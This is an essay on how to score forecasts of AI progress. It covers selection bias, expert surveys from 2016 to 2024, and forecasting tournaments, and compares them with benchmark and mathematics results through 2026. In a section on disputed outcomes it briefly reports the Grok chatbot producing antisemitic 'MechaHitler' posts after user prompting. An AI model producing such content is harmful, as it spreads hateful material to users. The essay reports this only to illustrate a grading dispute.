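Grading only the milestones AI has already reached can make a calibrated pool of forecasters look biased toward late dates. Suppose a pool gives each of 20 milestones a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If the pool is calibrated, about five will have arrived by then. All five will have arrived before the pool's median dates for them, because the median is the date by which the pool gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who grades only those five will find that all five forecasts were too late.

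*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that selecting cases by their outcomes can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a part that a good forecaster knows and a part that nobody can know. One forecaster used the known part correctly, and another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to it every time. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, someone who says every year that AI is about to reach every milestone will look impressive to anyone who checks only the milestones it reached. Lerch and colleagues advise never selecting cases by outcome. A scorer can safely select them by forecast instead, for example by looking at every milestone that the pool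 gave a 25% chance.

A question with a distant deadline can often resolve early in only one direction, which can bias scores based only on questions that have already resolved. For example, "Will AI do this by 2035?" can resolve yes in 2026, but it can't resolve no that early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in collections of questions that researchers use to test AI models as forecasters. In one collection, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early. In another, at least 10% were trivial to anyone who knew that they had already resolved, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The 2022 tournament's question about the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad is open to the same bias, since only a win could have settled it by 2025.

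The remedy is to score all 20 milestones at the same date, including the 15 that AI has not reached. Five arrivals out of 20 is what the pool forecast. When the probabilities differ, the expected number of arrivals is their sum. If the milestones are independent, a calibrated pool would see nine or more arrivals only about 4% of the time, so that result would be evidence that the pool's forecasts were too late. Paleka and colleagues recommend the stricter rule of keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the scoring date.

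Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they forecast how long patients will live and some are still alive when the study ends. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) describes a version of the percentile test for dates, called D-calibration, which sorts outcomes by percentile into ten equal bins. A patient who is still alive has no outcome percentile yet, so statisticians divide that patient's count among the percentiles that are still possible, as *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) explains.

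With four bins instead of ten, the AI example gives an even spread of five milestones per bin. The five milestones that arrived all fall in the earliest quarter of their forecast distributions. Each of the other 15 could still fall in any of the remaining three quarters, so it counts as a third of a milestone in each, which adds five to each of those quarters. The counts in those three quarters are assumed, because the 15 milestones have not arrived yet.

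### Four misses in the same direction

If a pool forecasts four benchmarks and all four outcomes are above its medians, the two-sided p-value of the sign test is 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the pool is unbiased and the outcomes are independent, each outcome has a 50% chance of landing above its median, so the chance that all four do is 1/16. The p-value is twice that because it also counts the case where all four land below. Five outcomes on the same side give a p-value of 0.0625, and it takes six to get below the threshold, at 0.031.

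The sign test ignores the size of the misses. If all four outcomes fall above the median, the p-value is 0.125, whether they are just above it or beyond the 90th percentile. But if the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, all four would fall beyond the 90th percentile only once in 10,000 times. Outcome percentiles therefore provide much stronger evidence than signs when there are few questions.

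Independence is the harder problem, since one advance can raise many scores at once. If four benchmarks always moved together, four misses would count as one, and the once-in-10,000 result would happen one time in ten. When benchmarks are partly correlated, the formula for the effective number of forecasters also gives the effective number of questions. Four benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones, and ten count as only 1.8. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of evenness in most applied work and prefer looking at the histogram.

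More benchmarks from the same year add little evidence of bias compared with outcomes from different years and of different kinds, such as test scores, revenue and prices. If a group of forecasters underestimated progress in five separate years, that is much stronger evidence of bias than if it underestimated progress on 20 benchmarks in one year.

### Outcomes that are disputed or change

All these measures assume that the outcome is settled. After Epoch AI published its comparison of forecasts with results for 2025, it revised the best score on OSWorld, a test of how well AI operates a computer, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The revision would have changed a pool's median forecast of 70% from a slight overestimate to a slight underestimate.

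The outcome can also depend on whose measurement is used. Sarma and colleagues report that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower benchmark scores than the developers' own. They also report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard and released a different version. A forecaster who expected outside scores to be used could seem to have underestimated progress merely because the organiser accepted the developers' numbers.

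Verbal predictions leave more room for judgment. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 AI systems in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excluded behaviour that users had encouraged. The chatbot Grok later produced antisemitic posts in the "MechaHitler" episode, partly because users had prompted it. The AI Futures Project, grading its own forecast, called the episode a potential counterexample and left open how much it should count. An unsympathetic reader could fairly have marked the prediction wrong.

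Organisers can avoid most such disputes if, before anyone forecasts, they name the source, the version of the test and the person who will decide the outcome. Where a dispute remains, the scorer can grade the question under both readings. If the pool's forecast is too slow under one reading and too fast under the other, the question is not evidence of bias in either direction.

### Revisions before the outcome is known

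Forecasts of human-level AI cannot yet be compared with outcomes, but forecasters do revise them. The direction of a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. If the members of a group expect to give an earlier date next year, they already have a reason to give an earlier date now.

Nordhaus turned this idea into a test of whether each revision to a forecast is correlated with the same forecaster's earlier revisions to it. The correlation should be zero. A positive correlation means that forecasters take in news too slowly, so their revisions tend to keep moving the forecast in the same direction. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987), 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices showed a positive correlation.

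Other forecasters revise their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, studied more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. They compared the sum of each person's squared changes in probability with how much more certain that person had become. For a rational forecaster, the two should be equal on average, but for these forecasters the sum was about 20% too high. Without checking, it is therefore unsafe to assume that AI forecasters revise too little.

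A single run of revisions in the same direction is not enough to show that a forecaster is biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks, at the start of 2026, that a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, and so gives it a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If it arrives in 2026, which has a 10% chance, the forecast rises to 100%. If it doesn't, four of the nine remaining years are before 2031, so the forecast falls to 44%. The average of the two is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%, so the expected revision is zero, even though the revision is downward nine times out of ten. Without any bias, this forecaster has a 70% chance of making three downward revisions in three years, with the median date moving half a year later each time.

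A run of revisions toward earlier dates can also be rational. A forecaster who thinks a war or a ban might delay AI by decades should move their forecast slightly earlier each year that neither happens. In both cases, many small revisions in one direction balance a small chance of a large revision in the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, when people report only an expected value, such as an average date, a rational forecaster would very probably produce any given sequence of revisions, however lopsided, in some situation.

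A sequence of probabilities is more informative because probabilities must stay between 0 and 100%. Very large swings back and forth can show that a single forecaster is irrational, but a single sequence of small steps cannot.

The evidence for bias also depends on how many revisions in a row go the same way. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050, then 2030, then 2029 by August 2021. If revisions were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The pattern hints at bias, particularly because the first two revisions were of 20 years each, but people also tend to notice such sequences because they are striking.

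Combining many sequences of revisions gives stronger evidence. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) examines how to pool revisions across different events when each event has only a few forecasts. Pooling across people helps much less because AI forecasters respond to the same news. If a dozen people revise their dates after the same model release, the evidence is much closer to one independent revision than to twelve. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and several moved them later from 2025 to 2026.

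## Past predictions and surveys of AI researchers

Since the 1950s, people have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 AI predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 forecasts into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group's answers. Some statements required a judgement call. If someone predicts AI "within thirty years", the coder has to decide whether the forecast is 30 years or the midpoint of the range, 15.

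The predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, including 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert predictions and past failed ones.

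The comparison with non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public dataset has no column for who was an expert. The labels apparently came from a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts that Armstrong and Sotala reported. Because of the misreading, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

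Armstrong found differences after regrouping the predictions by the person's field. Researchers working on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years away.

The comparison with past failures has a different weakness, because only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012. A 1990 prediction that AI was 50 years away could not have. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that the later predictions will fail too, but it does raise the suspicion that people say "about 20 years" whatever the year. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, is a cleaned version of the collection and weakly supports this suspicion. Predictions made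 after 2000 put AI about as far away as earlier ones did, although most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. In the cleaned dataset, a person's age has almost no correlation (−0.017) with the number of years they expected AI to take, whereas the law implies that older people would expect it sooner.

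### Do people who enter the field expect AI too soon?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers probably tend to give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random. People's views about AI timelines depend partly on what they know and partly on how hopeful they are about technology in general, and hopeful people are more likely to make a career in AI.

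Suppose that well-informed people would give dates averaging 2060, the correct date. Their dates vary only because of temperament, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If only the half with the earlier dates go into AI, the researchers' average will be 2044, a systematic bias of 16 years.

AI Impacts estimated the real effect from the gaps between groups in the cleaned dataset. For predictions made since 2000, the medians were as follows.

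| Group | Predictions | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave dates several decades earlier than everyone else except futurists. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias and concludes that the predictions on record are probably too early by "roughly decades".

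The evidence for that figure is thin, since two of the four groups have only six predictions each. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also mentions another survey that found little difference between computer scientists and other academics. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain the gaps, because people who work on AGI may know something that others don't. When two groups disagree by 20 years, at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which until the outcome is known.

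A related bias comes from who makes public predictions. MIRI, the research institute that commissioned the original database, notes that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make them. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave later dates, while the rest gave roughly the same ones. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this effect shifts predictions by less than a decade.

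Outcomes provide some evidence for this second bias. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset put AI less than 30 years ahead, and all were too early. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a larger survey from the period, which suggests that most computer scientists in the 1970s did not expect human-level AI before 2014. More recently, *2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions about 2025, made from 2023 onwards, mostly overestimated AI. It adds that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

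These comparisons suggest that people who volunteer predictions expect AI sooner than their colleagues do, but the comparisons can't show whether AI researchers as a whole expect it too soon. The best evidence on that question comes from surveys of researchers who haven't volunteered an opinion.

### Two wordings, two dates

The largest of these is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the organisers kept their invitations vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part, so that the survey would not attract only people with strong views. About 15% of the researchers they contacted responded, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues take this low figure as evidence that enthusiasts did not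 dominate the answers. It also means that most respondents had given the question limited thought.

Half of the survey's respondents, chosen at random, named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. If respondents had settled views, both wordings would produce about the same curve.

They did not. The table gives the median answer to each question in 2023, before any curve-fitting, from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

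| Milestone | Respondents who named years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling, from 17 years to 34, when they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Respondents were randomly assigned to one wording or the other, so the difference must come almost entirely from the question.

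Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate dates, so Grace and colleagues give the wordings equal weight. Scoring the forecasts for all the tasks in the survey, including those AI has not accomplished, could help show which wording is more accurate.

The choice of milestone matters even more. With both wordings combined, the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and of full automation of labor by 2116. That gap of 69 years compares with 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022. Because the two definitions are nearly the same, a reader could accurately report either the 2040s or the 2110s as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything. Both dates also depend on how the answers are pooled.

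Grace and colleagues derived a third date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This calculation assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Their answers therefore suggest that the remaining distance might take less than 19 years.

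This makes the FAOL date look more like a product of the question than a considered forecast. It doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because the same people supplied the estimates of past progress.

Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Two small panels recruited from different regions could therefore give forecasts a decade apart, even if they answered the same question.

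### A share of votes reported as a probability

People who write up a survey can also misread its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Members forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report first presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

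Two readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 20% would choose it even if it didn't. She should then expect a vote share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answers that 23% will choose "rapid" must believe rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The expected vote share equals the probability only under special assumptions, such as a panel that always votes unanimously for the correct scenario.

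The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The organisers used squared error, so the best forecast was the average share, 36% in this example. If they had used absolute error, it would have been the median share, 20%, because the expert thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

Some panel members probably answered the simpler question that the report described, so no formula can recover the panel's real probabilities. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had answered the simpler question. The scenarios took up more than three pages, which made it easy to lose track of the exact question.

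The institute changed the report to describe the 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote provides an outcome against which to score forecasts. That aim is reasonable, but the design made the question harder to answer and to report. The institute could also have asked for each member's own probability, even though it could not have scored the answers. The mistake concerned only one of 18 questions, but that question was among the few about the overall speed of AI progress.

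### Scoring the surveys of 2016 and 2022

The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. By 2023, enough of the predicted dates had passed for a first assessment. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander concluded that the researchers' predictions were too early for six tasks and too late for six, mostly by only a few years. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

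This tally is less certain than the even score suggests. Alexander's table lists six tasks that AI accomplished before the median date, such as writing simple Python programs. The number of tasks that the researchers predicted too early could be anywhere from five to nine, depending on how one counts near misses. Five tasks, including folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, had median dates before 2023, but AI had not done them. AI did three others up to a year late, and another was due in 2023 itself.

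Alexander's tables are also inconsistent. The 2016 table lists transcribing speech as well as a person and constructing a video from a new angle as tasks AI has achieved, but the table for the next survey lists both as not yet achieved. Without those two tasks, the researchers predicted dates that were too late for four tasks instead of six.

A fairer test selects tasks by their forecast dates instead of by their outcomes. The researchers gave 11 tasks a median date of 2023 or earlier, and therefore at least an even chance that AI would do them by then. AI had done five of them. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect about six or more, so this test does not suggest that the researchers' dates for near-term tasks were too late.

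But this result also depends on the question's wording. Researchers asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes said 2020. Those asked for the probability that it would do so by 2026 said 50%. AI did it in 2021, so the first forecast was one year too early and the second was five years too late.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and counted nine tasks that the researchers had predicted too late and none that they had predicted too early. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of such an early arrival. However, no forecast could yet have counted as too early, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024.

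The nine misses also have fewer than nine separate causes. AI had done three of the tasks before the survey began, including poker at championship level in 2019, which the researchers expected in 2027. These errors were about what AI could already do, and some respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include such tasks. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, did five more of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

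AI had not done the other 29 tasks when the survey took place, and it did six of them within about a year. If the researchers had given each task a 10% chance of being done by then, the expected number would have been about three. The forecasts in the 2022 survey were therefore probably too slow, but the evidence for this is one large surprise and a few small ones.

Alexander suspects that the good result in 2016 was partly luck. Suppose researchers say "about six years" whenever a task seems hard but feasible. In 2016 they would name 2022, and in 2022 they would name 2028. If AI does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the same habit produced both. In the six years between the surveys, the median task's predicted date moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. Grace and colleagues compared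 18 tasks and found that the predicted dates for 15 had moved later since 2016.

Only about 6% of the researchers in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016, so any habitual error in the forecasts is shared across the field rather than limited to a few individuals.

The researchers also poorly predicted the order in which AI would accomplish the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022, they expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when Alexander wrote. Shifting every date earlier by the same number of years would not have corrected the order.

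### The mathematics milestone

The largest error measurable so far concerns mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could feasibly solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" by 2050, 27 years later. An example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than a thousand researchers gave a median of about 2054 in December 2024.

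AI reached the milestone in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists several results from that year. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Claude Fable 5 had found. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, citing OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from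 AI.

The 2024 survey's 30-year forecast for this milestone was about 28 years too long, whichever reading is used. AI reached the milestone by May 2026 if any long-standing problem counts, or that September if only a Millennium Prize problem does.

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish. The median date was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 survey, which combined both wordings, put it in 2045. The 2026 results show that all three dates were too late. The 2016 survey was off by about 40 years, whereas its errors on near-term tasks were mostly small and ran in both directions.

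These misses concern two closely related tasks, and a fair grading would cover all the others, including those AI still cannot do. Even so, the 28-year gap is far larger than any error Alexander found in the other direction.

The December 2024 answer of 2054 was 30 years away, which also fits an old joke that Alexander describes. "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that people always forecast transformative AI about 30 years ahead. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which current research could lead there, and near enough that the forecaster doesn't have to name an insurmountable obstacle.

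Although AI researchers are supposedly selected for optimism, the dates they predicted for mathematics were far too late. None of this evidence supports the idea that they generally expect success decades too soon. The selection effect could still exist, because people outside the field might have given even later dates. But it was not the largest error in these surveys, and correcting for it by moving the researchers' dates later would have made the mathematics forecasts worse.

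### What a larger sample changes

The 2023 survey had almost four times as many participants as the 2022 survey, which narrowed the confidence interval around its average HLMI curve. Grace and colleagues caution that respondents agreed with one another no more than before. A large sample did not make the forecasts accurate either, since the median of more than a thousand answers about mathematics in 2024 was wrong by nearly three decades.

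A large sample does help expose errors that a small group might never notice. Grace and colleagues had enough respondents to divide them at random between two wordings of the question, and found that one wording doubled the time to a 50% chance of HLMI. A team of five or eight who all answer the same version have nothing to compare their answers with, and splitting so few people in two would mostly measure noise. Instead, each member can answer both versions. A member who says HLMI will have a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years in one version, but only a 30% chance in the other, has contradicted herself and has to decide which answer she believes before the team combines its forecasts.

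## Forecasting tournaments with known outcomes

The surveyed researchers were busy with other work, and most had given the question little thought. Tournament forecasters, by contrast, choose to take part, can usually look things up and revise their forecasts before the deadline, and may win money for accuracy. Three tournaments with questions about AI have enough known outcomes to score. Their forecasts all predate ChatGPT, or nearly do, so they show how forecasters did before the current generation of AI.

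### The Metaculus tournament

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had 111 questions, some due within six months and others after more than six years. Prieto analysed the 69 that had clear outcomes by June 2023. For each question, Prieto scored Metaculus's aggregate forecast as it stood when the question closed. The aggregate gives more weight to people with better records.

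| Category | Typical question | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The best score on a test of language or image processing | Too slow |
| Computing power | Chip performance per dollar, or the combined power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too fast |
| Papers | The number of preprints in one branch of machine learning by a given date | Too fast |
| Economy | The market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too fast, but within the range of chance |

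These errors cancelled out across all 69 questions, and Prieto found no overall bias. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories is unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence is weakest for the economic questions.

Prieto considers but doubts the reading that AI improves at tests faster than people expect while its effects on the world arrive more slowly, because some of the measures other than test scores have little to do with AI progress. The supercomputers on the TOP500 list mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of preprints over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

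The forecasts were also not very accurate. Metaculus scores numerical forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a forecast that treats every permitted value as equally likely scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% scored zero or below. Either the questions were unusually hard or the forecasters put in less effort, despite the prize money. Forecasts on questions that closed about two years before the outcome scored no worse than those on questions that closed within a year of it.

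When the forecasters overestimated an outcome, they often did so by a wide margin. In those cases, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and 50th percentiles. If the pool were calibrated, the outcome would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Metaculus had run a smaller series in late 2019 and early 2020, on a separate part of its site, for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto scored the 34 questions that had resolved. The forecasters averaged 1.77 on the numerical questions, much better than in the later tournament, and 0.25 on the yes-or-no questions, which are scored on a different scale. Neither set of forecasts showed any bias.

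This result is weak evidence that the more select group was less biased, because only 11 of the 34 questions were numerical. With 11 independent outcomes, the average percentile of an unbiased pool can easily fall anywhere from 33 to 67, so a bias of ten points would usually have gone unnoticed. The questions may also have been easier.

Metaculus later scored all 152 AI questions that had resolved on its site, partly in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. On the 88 numerical questions, the crowd's continuous ranked probability score was 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats all values as equally likely. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was a seemingly poor 0.207, though a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse nearly a quarter of the time in a simulation.

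Neither score shows the direction of the errors. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress. So in the summer of 2021 there were no good grounds for thinking that AI forecasters generally underestimated progress.

### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH and MMLU

A month later, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays its forecasters for accuracy. The prize pool for each benchmark was $5,000 across all four years, or roughly $80 per forecaster.

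MATH contains competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether an AI can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark is a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures for an AI to classify, with the pictures altered to fool the AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual record |
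|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% range. In 2021 the forecasters expected the MATH record to reach about 52% by mid-2025. Steinhardt found that startlingly fast, but AI reached 50.3% by mid-2022. AI progressed less than the forecasters expected only on a test of robustness to altered pictures.

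The MATH error was so large partly because of a coincidence. Google announced Minerva, the model that set the record, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as overestimating progress, even though it would have been far below the record on 1 July.

The Hypermind forecasters may have been poorly paid or had poor tools. On some questions, the platform limited how wide a forecast they could enter, which may have made their ranges too narrow. Lifland, who forecast the same questions, thought that without the limit, his 90% range would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his range.

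Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH record in 2026, with no limit on its width. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Despite better pay and better software, a team with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI had given about a three-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be below the level AI reached in June 2022.

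After this, Steinhardt decided to forecast too. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes a one-hour meeting in July 2022 at which his research group made forecasts for 30 June 2023. The members listed considerations, looked up facts and wrote down first forecasts, then discussed and revised them. By the forecast date, the MATH record was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself.

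Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared these results with the forecasts. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, slightly below what he had expected, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, slightly above. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but a little higher, and did slightly better overall.

The Hypermind forecasters gave a narrower range on MATH, and it contained the result. They missed again on MMLU, where the result was far outside their range. In July, Steinhardt had published his reasoning, pointing out that their MMLU median, then 72.5%, was lower than the 74.2% he thought AI could reach by combining two existing methods. The question stayed open for another month, until mid-August. One participant suspected that the platform's display of the current record drew less informed forecasters toward it. Another possibility is that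 some forecasts were left over from the previous year.

Sarma and colleagues interpret the second year's results as showing that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration while superforecasters had not. The claim about researchers is doubtful because there were no first-year forecasts from them for comparison. Steinhardt had the impression that researchers had been even further off than the Hypermind pool, but he based this on informal conversations and his own surprise. The researchers who did well in the second year were his group and the experts in another tournament, who made formal forecasts with a little money at stake. Steinhardt thinks the extra effort explains part of the difference, and that researchers who volunteer a forecast may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

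They were also forecasting just after an unexpected jump in the MATH record. Anyone who knew about Minerva in July 2022 started from 50% instead of 7%, and the record then rose by 19 points in a year, compared with 43 the year before. Forecasters in August 2021 had expected about 21% for June 2023. Two benchmarks can't show how much of the improvement came from a better method and how much from a better starting point, and Steinhardt warns about drawing conclusions from so few.

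### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants forecast from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Each participant first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and revision. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also had an incentive to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

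The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions among the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row refers to July 2025, when AI systems first achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
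|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probability of any exact test score is close to zero, so the first three rows must refer to a range, presumably the actual score or higher. If so, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 79th percentile of the experts'. The experts' probability for QuALITY is close to 50%, the value it would have if their median forecast had matched the result, so their forecast for that test was nearly right.

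The experts' figures probably rest on few people. If only about two dozen experts answered the benchmark questions, as was the case for the question about the date of advanced AI, two or three with unusual views could have moved those figures noticeably.

The Olympiad result should be treated with separate caution because only a win could have settled that question by 2025. Without that row, the averages rise to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. Both groups still underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters more than experts.

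#### What discussion changed

Discussion helped the superforecasters take in at least one piece of information they had missed. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt attributes this to their overlooking the Minerva result, perhaps for lack of time. By October they had raised their forecasts substantially. One forecaster cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The group only partly heeded the warning, since its final forecast still gave the actual outcome less than a 10% chance.

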